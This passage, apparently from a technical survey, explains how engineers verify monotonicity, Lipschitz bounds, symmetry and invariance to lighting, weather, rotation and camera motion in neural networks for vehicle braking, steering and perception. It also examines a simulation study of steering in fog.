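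A network can be monotone even if some of its weights are negative. For example, ReLU(v) − 0.5·ReLU(v − 0.5) never decreases, because its slope is 0, then 1, then 0.5. Requiring non-negative weights in a ReLU network rules out this function and every other function that rises and then levels off, because sums of ReLU neurons with non-negative weights are always convex, so their slope never decreases. This excludes a braking demand that flattens out near the limit of the brakes, though the minimum demand v²/(2s) is convex in v.

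*Monotonic Neural Network* (2021), a study of cooling plants, also found that non-negative weights reduced the model's ability to fit nonlinear relations. Better architectures exist. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) describes a 1998 design by Sill that takes the maximum within groups of neurons and then the minimum of those maxima, so its output can level off. Max-Monotone Networks, from *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), can approximate any continuous, bounded monotone function with bounded partial derivatives as closely as desired.

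That theorem guarantees that a good network exists, but training may not find it. In an experiment on electricity grids, *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) found monotone networks harder to train than ordinary ones. The constraint can improve accuracy if the rule is true, because every function it excludes is wrong. In MathWorks' *Building Confidence in AI with Constrained Deep Learning*, a monotone network estimated the remaining life of a turbine engine better than a convolutional network did, but this is a vendor's example and reports only one test engine.

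Proving the property after training does not restrict the architecture or reduce accuracy if the proof succeeds. If it fails, developers have to train again, usually with a penalty for violations, and a penalty on sampled pairs of inputs does not guarantee the property between the samples. No published study seems to compare the accuracy of both approaches on the same vehicle function, so a supplier would have to try both.

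*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) takes an intermediate approach. It adds two simple networks to a large one. These compute a lower and an upper limit for the values in the large network's last hidden layer, and the method clips the values to those limits. The verifier can then ignore the large network and check the property for all values between the limits. A final training phase adjusts the weights until no counterexample remains. On synthetic data, this removed all violations of monotonicity.

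The guarantee may be more restrictive than it seems. The check treats the hidden values of the two runs as independent, and it also covers pairs of identical inputs. If the check holds exactly, any two hidden values between the limits must therefore produce the same output for the same input, so the large network contributes nothing. A robustness rule is less restrictive because it lets the two outputs differ by a stated amount.

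### Turning tests into a proof

Once a network is known to be monotone, a finite number of tests can prove an output bound over a continuous range. Suppose a network N must output a deceleration of at least v²/(2s), and that its output never falls as speed v rises and never rises as distance s grows. Consider all speeds from 20 to 22 metres per second and all distances from 45 to 50 metres. N's output is lowest at 20 metres per second and 50 metres. The required deceleration is highest at 22 metres per second and 45 metres, where it is 5.4 metres per second squared. If one test shows that N outputs at least 5.4 at the first point, N meets the requirement at every speed and distance in these ranges.

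This makes the car brake too hard, since 4 would be enough at the tested point. Halving the cell in both directions reduces the figure to 4.6. But smaller cells need more tests, and the number grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 100 steps per input, a function of two inputs needs 10,000 tests and a function of five needs 10 billion.

*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) uses points of this kind to train a monotone network so that its predictions always stay on the safe side. The method suits only certain functions, and the paper leaves functions with more inputs to future work.

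### A cap on how fast the output changes

Monotonicity fixes the direction of a change but not its size. A network that goes from no braking to full braking when the speed rises by 0.1 metres per second can be perfectly monotone. A Lipschitz bound limits the size:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in X.

K is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. It limits changes around every input, whereas local robustness limits them around only one. Boetius and Leue write this limit in the two-copy form, where the verifier has to show that K‖x − x′‖ − ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ is never negative. They point out that many architectures always have some finite K, so only its size is informative.

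For b, the smallest valid K in the maximum norm is 3.5. Where both neurons are active, b = 1.5v − 2d, so if v rises by t and d falls by t, the demand rises by 3.5t. A faster method estimates K by multiplying one factor per layer. The first layer can enlarge a change at most threefold and the second at most 1.5 times, which gives 4.5. This overestimates K because only one of the two hidden neurons can enlarge a change threefold, and in a deep network such errors multiply.

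A separate cap for each input is often easier to use, because speed and distance have different units. Suppose v = 1 stands for 40 metres per second, d = 1 for 100 metres and b = 1 for a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared. The braking demand, in metres per second squared, then changes by at most 0.375 for each metre per second of speed and 0.2 for each metre of distance. If the speed reading is wrong by at most 0.5 metres per second and the distance reading by at most 1 metre, the braking demand is wrong by at most 0.39 metres per second squared in any situation.

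A cap on how fast the output may change can conflict with the braking the car needs. If the brakes can reach 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second must brake fully when it is 25 metres from an obstacle. If its braking demand may change by only 0.2 metres per second squared per metre, it has to brake slightly harder than v²/(2s) requires between 40 and 25 metres. At low speeds the required braking rises much more steeply just before the obstacle, so a single cap for all speeds has to be either loose at high speeds or restrictive at low speeds.

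According to Boetius and Leue, verifiers could not prove properties over the entire input range in 2017, but specialised methods have since proved some. Boetius and Leue suggest that branch and bound is faster than the worst case implies because trained networks use only a small part of their possible combinations of active neurons. Their own paper reports no experiments.

### Mirrored roads

Suppose that a network steers from the car's offset from the lane centre e, its heading error h and the curvature of the road k, all positive to the left. Mirroring the road reverses all three signs, and the steering s should reverse as well:

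s(−e, −h, −k) = −s(e, h, k)

This is an equivariant in Salay and Czarnecki's sense. To prove it, engineers give the second copy of the network the negated inputs, and the verifier bounds the sum of the two outputs. The bound should be a small tolerance, not zero. Wurm makes this point about a related rule, that an output must not depend on certain inputs, because a trained network will usually break the exact rule by a margin too small to matter. Mirroring undoes itself when applied twice. Wurm also proves that a similar check, whether a classification stays the same under a change of this kind, is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

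A simple construction makes the proof unnecessary. Take any network g and steer with

s(x) = (g(x) − g(mirrored x)) / 2.

Mirroring x swaps the two terms, which reverses the sign. This also works for a camera network far too large for a two-copy proof, because mirroring an image is easy to define in pixels, but the car has to run the network twice for each image.

The harder problem is whether the rule is right. It is reasonable for following a single marked lane, but on a two-way road with right-hand traffic, the mirrored image shows a car in the oncoming lane. That car should move back across the road instead of holding its lane as the original car does. An off-centre camera also breaks the symmetry.

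### Fuel injection and battery charge

The most detailed vehicle results concern sensitivity to noise, not monotonicity. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider et al., 2020), a collaboration between Bosch and Carnegie Mellon University, studies a virtual sensor, a program that estimates a quantity the car does not measure directly. This one is a neural network that estimates how much fuel an injector delivered, using a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another. It has one hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons, because it must fit in an engine controller, and was trained on 20,000 data points.

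The measured noise was about 1% for the first sensor and 0.1% for the second. For each of 1,000 test points, a mixed-integer solver calculated the largest error that noise within these limits could cause. This took 15 to 20 minutes per network. The table shows the average relative error over the test points.

| Training | No noise | Random noise | Worst noise (proved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.6% | 8.8% | 45.6% |
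| With noisy examples added | 6.8% | 7.9% | 35.1% |
| For provable robustness | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.5% |

Random noise hardly affects the standard network, since errors in many readings mostly cancel out. The worst noise moves every reading in the most harmful direction at once. A drifting sensor could come closer to this worst case than ordinary noise does. Training for provable robustness cut the worst case by almost two thirds, but it made the estimates about 60% less accurate when there was no noise.

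The 16.5% is an average of 1,000 worst cases, so single estimates can be further off. In the lowest fifth of the fuel range, the average is 34.5%. The engine's upper range matters more, and Wong and colleagues also trained a network to target that range. For the top 40% of fuel quantities, its average proved worst-case error was 10.7%, against 17.8% for the standard network, and its error without noise was 3%, against 2.7%, which seems a much better trade-off. All these limits hold only around the test points, whereas a Lipschitz bound would cover every reading the sensors can produce.

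Physics suggests two monotone rules for a network that estimates a battery's state of charge. According to *Constrained optimal control of monotone systems with applications to battery fast-charging* (2023), the voltage of a resting cell generally rises with its state of charge. During charging, current through the cell's internal resistance adds to the measured voltage, so 100 amperes through 1 milliohm adds 0.1 volts. At a fixed current, temperature and recent history, a higher voltage should therefore never lower the estimated charge. At a fixed voltage, a higher charging current should never raise the estimate, because more of the reading comes from the resistance.

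A tight Lipschitz bound would be a mistake for some battery cells. In lithium iron phosphate cells, the voltage hardly changes over much of the charging range, so a correct estimate of charge has to change a lot when the voltage changes by a few millivolts.

MathWorks proposes the rule that a phone battery's charge rises while the phone is plugged in and falls while someone uses it unplugged. The second half would be false for an electric car, because the car recharges its battery when it brakes. The direction of the current would be a better condition than whether the car is plugged in.

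### Where the rules are wrong or say too little

Even the rule that a car should brake harder at higher speed has exceptions. Suppose a traffic light turns amber for 3 seconds when a car is 40 metres from the stop line. At 10 metres per second, the car would need 4 seconds to reach the line, so it should stop, which takes gentle braking of 1.25 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, stopping would take 5 metres per second squared, but the car can pass the line in 2 seconds, so it is better not to brake. A proof of monotonicity would certify the wrong behaviour in this case. Engineers can restrict the rule to obstacles in the car's path if the network has an input that distinguishes them.

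In chassis control, a tyre's braking force rises as the wheel begins to slip and falls once it slips too much, so a network that estimates this force must not be monotone in slip.

Whole driving systems break the expected order as well. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) analyses a simulated car with three levels of braking and a neural obstacle detector, and reduces the work by treating safety as monotone in the car's distance and speed. The mechanics support this assumption. In the car-following model of *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026), a car that starts no faster and applies no more engine torque than another never ends up closer to the vehicle ahead. An autopilot's decisions may not preserve this order. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues call an autopilot rational if,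 whenever it passes a difficult test, it also passes easier ones of the same kind. They tested eight open autopilots, and most failed this requirement or a related one, that a car able to complete a manoeuvre should also complete it from any intermediate point. For such autopilots, a successful emergency stop from a short distance does not show that the car would stop from a longer one.

As with local robustness, a constant output satisfies every rule in this section. A network that never brakes is monotone, and one that always steers straight ahead obeys the mirror rule. Engineers therefore also need an output bound, such as the minimum demand v²/(2s).

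Most of these rules also depend on inputs with a physical meaning. Speed can rise while every other input stays fixed, but a camera image has no such input, and making one pixel brighter should not change the steering angle in any particular direction. Apart from mirroring, the whole-image changes that engineers can describe are mostly changes in how the camera sees the scene.

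## Invariance to light, weather, rotation and camera movement

A camera's image of the same bend in the road changes with the time of day, the weather and the tilt of the car. An invariance property requires a network to give the same or nearly the same answer throughout such changes. These changes move the image outside the small balls used to define local robustness, so researchers describe the change itself.

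Write g(x, θ) for the image that results when a change of strength θ acts on image x, where θ might be an angle or an increase in brightness. The input set contains g(x, θ) for every θ in a stated range Θ. For a classifier, the property is

class(g(x, θ)) = class(x) for every θ in Θ.

For a steering network f, it is |f(g(x, θ)) − f(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is the largest deviation the car can tolerate.

### Brightness as an extra layer

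Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, turned such changes into network layers. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, a change of brightness b and contrast c gives

x′ = min(1, max(0, z)), with z = (1 + c)·x + b.

Clipping z to the range 0 to 1 equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so two ReLU neurons per colour value compute the change exactly. Engineers place this layer in front of the network. The pixel values of the chosen image become fixed weights, and the combined network has only two inputs, b and c, however large the image is. Splitting the input set is therefore practical, since ten pieces per input make only 100 boxes.

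The bounds also become tighter because the verifier tracks how the pixels change together. Suppose a neuron detects the edge of a lane marking by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour, and their values are 0.4 and 0.6. Brightness may change by up to 0.1 either way. If each pixel has its own range, the difference can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, so the edge may vanish. If the input is instead the brightness change b, which is the same for both pixels, b cancels out and the difference is always 0.2. A contrast change of up to 10% keeps the difference between 0.18 and 0.22.

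Mohapatra and colleagues tested a traffic-sign classifier with four layers of 256 neurons and 94 to 95% accuracy, varying the lightness of the image on a scale from 0 to 1. With a separate range for each pixel, they could prove the classifier robust to lightness changes of only 0.005 on average. The extra layer raised this to 0.134, and also cutting the range into pieces raised it to 0.332. A plain search over lightness values found failures at 0.365 on average, so the proved range was close to the largest possible. These figures cover only misclassification as one randomly chosen wrong class.

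Some changes need no bounds because every case can be tested. A 32 by 32 pixel image has about a thousand possible shifts by whole pixels, so Mohapatra and colleagues ran the network on every one. Brightness varies continuously, so a search can always miss a failure between two values it tried.

### Rotation and the pixels in between

Rotation is harder because most pixels of the rotated image fall between pixels of the original. For each new pixel, software rotates its position back to find the matching point in the original, then uses bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels.

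A pixel 10 places to the right of the image centre shows dark road, with a value of 0.2. The pixel above it shows a lane marking, with a value of 0.9, and the one above that shows road again. After a rotation of 2°, the point that supplies the first pixel's value lies 0.35 pixels higher, and interpolation gives about 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.45. The value rises to about 0.9 at 5.7° and falls back to 0.2 at 11.5°. For a pixel 100 places from the centre, each such rise or fall takes only about 0.6°. The value therefore zigzags as the angle changes, and a straight-line bound over a wide range of angles fits it badly.

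Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, obtained sound linear bounds on these curves by combining sampling with optimisation:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at a sample of angles.
2. Fit a line that stays below all the sampled values and as close to them as possible.
3. Work out how far the true value could dip below the line between the samples, using a limit on how fast the value can change.
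4. Lower the line by that amount, and repeat the procedure for an upper line.

Suppose the line touches the curve at two samples half a degree apart, and the gap between line and curve can change by at most 0.2 per degree. The curve can then dip below the line by at most 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. With another sample in the middle, the limit drops to 0.025.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses two lines on each side instead of one. For a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, this raised the share of images proved robust to rotations of 10° from 20% to 48%.

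Verifiers still have to split a wide range of angles into small intervals. Mohapatra and colleagues showed that if a verifier proves a set of images in one pass with linear bounds, the proof also covers every weighted average of those images. Averaging an upright sign with the same sign tilted by 40° gives an image of two overlapping signs. The network may classify that image as something else, in which case no single pass can succeed. On their traffic-sign network, one pass covered 0.04° of rotation on average. Splitting the range into half-degree steps, with 100 finer pieces in each, extended the proofs to 31.5°, close to the 33.4° at which a search found failures.

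The rotation result most relevant to driving comes from Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. They trained a network to steer from real road images of 66 by 200 pixels and calculated how far rotating the image by up to 2° either way could change the steering angle. A car leaning in a corner produces a similar rotation.

| Training | Average steering error | Average width of the proved range |
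|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with rotated images added | 6.07° | 180° |
| The same, with random neurons switched off during training | 4.85° | 178° |
| For provable robustness | 5.36° | 5.43° |

A range of 180° covers every angle the network can output, so the first two proofs rule out no output. Training for provability reduced accuracy much less here than it did for the competition's image classifiers. The bounds came from interval arithmetic alone, with the angle split into small pieces, and took about a tenth of a second per image to compute.

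Newer methods have improved on most of the older figures. Yang and colleagues found that the 2019 layer method is strictly less precise for rotation than the method of Balunovic and colleagues, and *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) reports that such layers often give loose or useless bounds. A 2026 reimplementation of the two-line method cut the time for 5° rotations by up to 89% and tightened the bounds for 20° rotations by up to 7%. Current branch-and-bound verifiers would probably also narrow the 180° in the table, though no published result seems to show by how much.

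### Blur and camera movement

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using a small table of weights called a kernel. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) let the weights vary linearly with the strength of the blur. Each blurred pixel then varies linearly with the strength too, so the added layer represents the blur exactly. They report the first proofs of robustness to camera shake.

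A fixed kernel covers only one kind of blur, however. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) compares restricted blur with a broader set that combines general blur and independent pixel noise. The verifier proved 156 to 185 cases under restricted blur, depending on the direction of motion, but 53 to 126 under the combined changes.

The number of parameters matters in industrial use too. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) studies an airborne wildfire detector from the defence company Elbit Systems. The researchers added a fire pattern of strength α to a recorded infrared background and required that the detector's confidence never drop below its value at α = 1. This is a weak form of monotonicity for images, because the confidence may rise and then fall as long as it doesn't drop below its starting value. With this one parameter, the verifier settled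 every case within five minutes. A second property, with four parameters, let the fire's position and intensity and the sensor's blur vary, and was much harder to verify. The sensor manufacturer's blur function also contains operations that verifiers don't support, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate it, and the proof depends on how accurate that imitation is.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel et al., 2026) extends the line-fitting method to camera movement in three dimensions. It covers flat objects such as road signs and markings, because a fixed formula, called a homography, relates the images of a flat surface from two viewpoints. Camera movement also doesn't reveal hidden parts of a flat surface, as it can when the camera sees around the edges of other objects. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, for example,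 the point in the centre column of the new image was f·tan ψ pixels from the centre column of the old one, where f is the focal length in pixels. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turn of 1° shifts the point by 17 pixels.

The tests used 100 images from each of three data sets in the verification competition. For traffic signs, the method proved no cases, either for turns and tilts of up to 5° or for movements of up to 1 metre. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the traffic-sign cases. The bounds also enlarge the input set slightly, so a missing proof does not mean that the network misreads the sign. Real failures are likely, though, because networks of this kind also do badly under plain pixel noise. For a network that decides whether a runway is visible, the method proved invariance on 16% of images for movements of 10 centimetres and on 1% for rotations of 1°.

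Part of the difficulty comes from how software rotates images. Rotation leaves empty strips at the border, which the software usually fills with black, while a real camera would record more of the scene. When Durand and colleagues filled the strips with copied image content, the proved share on small colour photographs rose from 34% to 42% for rotations of up to 2.5°, but the traffic-sign result did not change.

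Successful proofs can cover very little camera movement. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark of indoor photographs with camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of about 0.00025°. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, such a rotation shifts the image by less than a hundredth of a pixel, and a running engine shakes a car's camera far more than that.

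### Lidar points

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. Rotating the cloud needs no interpolation, because each point moves along an arc. A point 20 metres ahead moves sideways by 20·sin θ metres, and for angles within 2° a linear function of θ approximates this to within 0.15 millimetres. Linear bounds therefore fit far better than for pixels. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) used such bounds to prove that classifications stay the same under rotation, shearing, twisting and tapering.

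Randomized smoothing works for lidar as well as for object detectors. *TPC* (2022) applies it to point clouds, which an attacker could change by moving or turning the sensor. *COMMIT* found that systems combining camera and lidar can have much better guarantees than systems with one kind of sensor, with a 53% improvement for rotation.

A rotated point cloud only approximates what a rotated sensor would record. The laser beams would hit the object in different places, and hidden parts might come into view. The proofs cover the original points moved to new positions.

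Engineers can also build the invariance into the architecture, as they can with monotonicity. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compared ten architectures for point clouds and found that built-in invariance works, with rotation causing no detectable change in accuracy for two of them. However, the built-in invariance made these networks more sensitive to noise, and ordinary networks trained on more widely rotated examples handled rotation nearly as well.

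### A steering network in fog, at night and under a low sun

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026), a simulation study, is the closest that published work has come to a road test of an invariance proof. Its four networks learned to steer from a front camera in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two drove a highway loop and two drove an arterial, a city road with tighter corners. On each road, one network trained only in clear conditions, and the other also trained in fog, night and low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, and the highway networks receive images of 84 by 28 pixels. A conventional controller held the speed at 20 miles per hour.

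To describe the weather, Ghalan and colleagues rendered the same view twice from the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. They then blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), for s between 0 and 1.

At s = 0 the image is clear, at s = 1 the fog is at full strength, and s is the only unknown. A real drive could not produce such a matching pair of clear and foggy images, because the car would never return to exactly the same position with only the fog changed.

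The tolerance comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the simulated Tesla Model 3 is 2.164 metres wide, mirrors included, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres to spare on each side. If the steering angle is wrong by a constant Δδ, the car's heading drifts steadily and its sideways offset after T seconds is

y = v²T²·Δδ/(2L),

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. Ghalan and colleagues set y to 0.668 metres and solved for Δδ, with v = 8.94 metres per second, L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds. The result is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84°. The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70° limit, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

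Then they ran the verifier at points along the whole route, 133 of them on the arterial. At each point it cut the range of s into 16 pieces and used linear relaxation to bound how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image. They averaged these deviations over the route and counted a condition as proved if the average could not exceed a tolerance of 0.0120 in either direction, even when s took a different value at every point. With four pieces instead of 16, one of the bounds was 1.07 times the tolerance.

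They also drove each network for three laps in each condition. The table leaves out the clear condition, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Road | Training | Condition | Laps | Largest offset | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.40 m | Yes |
| Highway | Clear only | Night, low sun | Left the lane | – | No |
| Highway | All conditions | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.11 m | Yes |
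| Highway | All conditions | Night | Stayed in lane | 0.26 m | Yes |
| Highway | All conditions | Low sun | Stayed in lane | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog, night, low sun | Left the lane | – | No |
| Arterial | All conditions | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.59 m | No |
| Arterial | All conditions | Night | Stayed in lane | 0.30 m | No |
| Arterial | All conditions | Low sun | Stayed in lane | 0.67 m | Yes |

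The proofs and the laps agree in ten of the twelve cases. In no case did a network with a proof leave its lane.

### Why two clean drives have no proof

The two disagreements occur in fog and at night on the arterial, for the network trained on all conditions. The network stayed in its lane in both cases, but the proof failed. A loose bound could have caused the failure, so Ghalan and colleagues searched for violations. They found sequences of strengths, one for each point on the road, that raise the average deviation to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. The property is false in both cases, so no sound verifier could prove it.

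Each lap applies one fog strength to the entire road, and no single strength makes this network exceed the limit. The proof must also cover fog that varies from point to point in whatever way pushes the steering furthest to one side. Real fog is patchy, so there is some reason to include varying strengths, but the proof then also has to cover fog that switches between thick and thin about every 14 metres, always where the switch affects the steering most.

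The study takes the worst of the 16 pieces of s at every point on the route and then averages the bounds. A proof for a single shared strength would match the laps more fairly and need little extra computation. Engineers would average the bounds over the route separately for each piece and then take the worst average.

Ghalan and colleagues also stress that one bound covers 10¹³³ combinations, ten strengths at each of 133 points, which they say nobody could drive or sample. Nobody could drive them all, but 1,330 runs of the network would find the worst one, because the points contribute separately to the average and the worst combination therefore has the worst strength at each point. The proof adds coverage of the strengths between the ten samples.

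### Worse at half strength

The arterial network trained only on clear conditions deviated most at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. In fog, its average deviation was 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41 and 0.69 times at full strength. Under low sun, it was 1.87 times the tolerance at s = 0.60 and 0.37 times at full strength. Tests that rendered only the two ends of the range would have missed both peaks. On the highway, full strength was always the worst single strength.

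Ghalan and colleagues conclude that these peaks explain why the car left its lane on every lap in fog and under low sun. That does not follow, because the laps used full fog and full low sun, where the calculated deviation is well within the tolerance. By the study's own criterion, the car should have stayed in its lane, so the criterion was wrong at the only strength tested on the track. The proof's verdict was right, but it was based on strengths that were not tested there. Laps at intermediate strengths would show whether the peaks are dangerous, but the study leaves them to future work.

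The fog peak is also only just above the limit. The tolerance depends on T, the time for which a steering error is assumed to last. Ghalan and colleagues did not measure T independently but chose 1.85 seconds based on when the highway laps began to leave the lane. The agreement on the highway is therefore partly a result of fitting T, although every highway verdict stays the same for T within a range whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. The arterial is a better test because T was not fitted to it, and four of its six cases agree.

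The tolerance is proportional to 1/T², so a small change in T can decide whether a close result exceeds the limit. At T = 1.84 seconds, the fog peak drops from 1.01 to 1.00. At 1.5 seconds, which the study cites as a typical human reaction time to a surprise, the tolerance is 52% larger and the fog peak falls to 0.66. The violations for the network trained on all conditions fall to about 0.8, and only the low-sun peak, at 1.23, still exceeds the limit. T has to suit the network and the road, and a human reaction time won't necessarily do so.

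Higher speed also shrinks the tolerance. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second and the same T, it falls by a factor of 11, to less than 0.08° of steering.

### What the average hides

The tolerance formula assumes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the study compares the tolerance with the average error over a whole lap, which takes several minutes. Suppose fog makes the network steer wrongly by ten times the tolerance at two neighbouring points and not at all elsewhere. The average over 133 points is 0.15 of the tolerance, so the condition counts as proved. Yet an error of that size uses up the spare 0.668 metres in about 0.6 seconds, during which the network issues only three steering commands. Errors to the left in one part of the route can also cancel errors to the right in another when they are averaged.

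Ghalan and colleagues first tried a limit on the single worst image instead, which rejected networks that drive cleanly. An average over a sliding window of about T seconds would fit the derivation better than either. It would need more points, because the current ones are 1.6 seconds apart. Averaging may also explain the failed laps at full fog. The arterial is straight for about three quarters of its length, and its tightest corners have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, so an error confined to a corner would hardly affect the average.

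Like local robustness, invariance has the further weakness of being judged against the network's own answer on the clear image, which may be wrong. The arterial network trained on all conditions strayed up to 0.40 metres from the lane centre in clear weather. The proof succeeded for low sun, where the network strayed 0.67 metres, the entire margin, and failed for night, where it strayed less than half as far.

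The proofs are still useful. The refusal in fog, for example, looks justified in hindsight. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more networks for the arterial on all conditions and tested their driving against a stricter limit. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

### Whether the blended images are real

A proof over s covers blended images, but blending a clear image with one of thick fog does not give an image of thin fog. In the standard physical model, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera through fog is exp(−βd), where d is the distance and β the density of the fog. The rest of the pixel is the colour of the fog. For thick fog with β = 0.03 per metre, the blend at s = 0.5 can be compared with real fog of half the density.

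| Distance | Thick fog | Blend at s = 0.5 | Real fog of half the density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 87% | 86% |
| 100 m | 5% | 52% | 22% |

At short range, the blend and real fog look almost the same. At 100 metres, the blend shows more than twice as much of the road as real fog would, because a blend at s = 0.5 always keeps at least half of the clear image. A network might steer well on the blend because the distant road is still visible, so a proof for all values of s would not rule out a failure in real thin fog. The peak at s = 0.41 could be an artefact for the same reason.

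Blends of day and night are even odder because they combine daylight with headlight glow on the road. Dusk may look roughly like this, but nobody has checked whether it does.

Ghalan and colleagues did try the physical formula. Its one parameter has a physical meaning, and it matched the simulator's fog reasonably well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in pixel values on the road. They dropped it because the networks reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. The verification tool in *DeepCert* (2021) uses an even simpler description of haze, a blend of the image with a single fog colour. Proofs based on such formulas may not carry over to other fog, because a formula can fit the pixels well and still affect a network differently.

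This objection also applies to the simulator, which computes its fog from a formula. The study contains no real photographs. Its researchers considered a public data set that pairs photographs of the same places in good and bad weather, but the photographs come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and the traffic also differ. They left out rain because the simulator draws it at random, so it changes from frame to frame and two fixed images cannot represent it.

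Engineers could check a proof against real fog by recording a road with a fixed camera as fog forms, then measuring how far the network's output on each photograph is from its outputs on the blends. Like the error of the learned image models, this distance is known only for the images tested, so it would give evidence that the proof applies to real fog, but no guarantee.

### Where invariance should stop

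Fog does not change the shape of the road, so it makes sense to require the same steering in clear weather and in fog, but requiring the same speed would be wrong. If fog cuts the view to 50 metres, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within that distance only from about 18 metres per second or less, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second has to slow down. The speed command should instead be monotone, meaning that raising the fog parameter s never raises the speed. The verifier needs only s and a second copy of the network to check this.

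Invariance can also fail at the far end of a range. In fog so thick that the camera records uniform grey, an empty road and a road with a pedestrian produce identical images, so no detector can keep its clear-weather answer for both. The range of s must therefore end while the pedestrian is still visible, and beyond that point the car needs an output that means "cannot see".

Invariance to a large change can be undesirable. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that the traffic-sign network's answer stays the same under a hue shift of up to 2.3 on average, on a scale where the full colour circle is 6. A shift of 2 turns red into green. This invariance does little harm for signs that differ in shape and symbol, but a network that reads traffic lights must not have it. Invariance to rotation should also be limited, because a blue sign with an arrow pointing down to the right tells drivers to pass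 on the right, and after a quarter turn clockwise it tells them to pass on the left.

An attacker can exploit invariance in lidar networks. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) points out that many of these networks recognise an object wherever it is, because their features do not change when a group of points moves. If someone copies the points of a real car to an empty stretch of road, the network reports a car there. Robustness proofs don't rule out this attack, because they require the network to keep recognising the car when its points move.

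Whether a network's output should stay the same when the image changes also depends on the network's task. If the camera turns 5° to the left, a sign classifier should still classify a stop sign as a stop sign. For a steering network, the same change in the image occurs when the car is pointing 5° to the left of the lane direction, and the network should steer back to the right.

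## Consistency with geometry and physics

Geometry and physics rule out some outputs for any image. No pedestrian is four metres tall, and no car can move two metres sideways in a tenth of a second. Engineers can write down such limits without labelling images. The limits also do not depend on the network, whereas an invariance property compares the network's output on one image with its output on another.

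### What the world rules out

Several kinds of limit apply to networks in cars:

- An object's height in the image has to fit its distance.
- The left edge of a box lies to the left of its right edge.
- An object is in one place at a time, and two solid objects cannot fill the same space.
- An object does not jump between frames, and a cyclist does not become a pedestrian and then a cyclist again.
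- Two sensors that observe the same object should agree about it.
- A predicted path has to be one that a vehicle can follow.

The rule that two cars cannot overlap holds in three dimensions but not for their boxes in an image, which often overlap because one car is in front of the other.

The size rule uses the condition from Salay and Czarnecki that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet, or 2.44 metres, tall. In a camera without lens distortion, an upright object of height H at distance d appears

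h = f·H/d

pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person under 2.44 metres tall at 20 metres is at most 122 pixels high. Suppose a network reports a pedestrian at 20 metres in a box 200 pixels high. The box implies a height of 200 × 20/1,000 = 4 metres, so the box, the distance or the class is wrong. The rule does not identify which. If the box and the class are right, the person is at most 12.2 metres away, much closer than reported.

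The distance is never exact. If it may be wrong by a metre, the check has to assume 19 metres, which raises the limit to 128 pixels. The check also has no useful lower limit, since a child, or an adult half hidden by a parked car, can be very small in the image.

The rule for paths uses three successive predicted positions p₀, p₁ and p₂, separated by a time step Δt. If the acceleration never exceeds a, then

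‖p₂ − 2p₁ + p₀‖ ≤ a·Δt².

The expression on the left is the second difference, which is zero at constant velocity. With acceleration capped at 8.8 metres per second squared, about nine tenths of gravity, and steps of 0.1 seconds, the limit is 0.088 metres. A car that moves from 0 to 2.0 metres in one step must therefore be within 8.8 centimetres of 4.0 metres after the next. This is a strict test for measured positions, because the middle position counts twice, so an error of 4.4 centimetres there changes the second difference by the full 8.8 centimetres.

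### Constraints on the output alone

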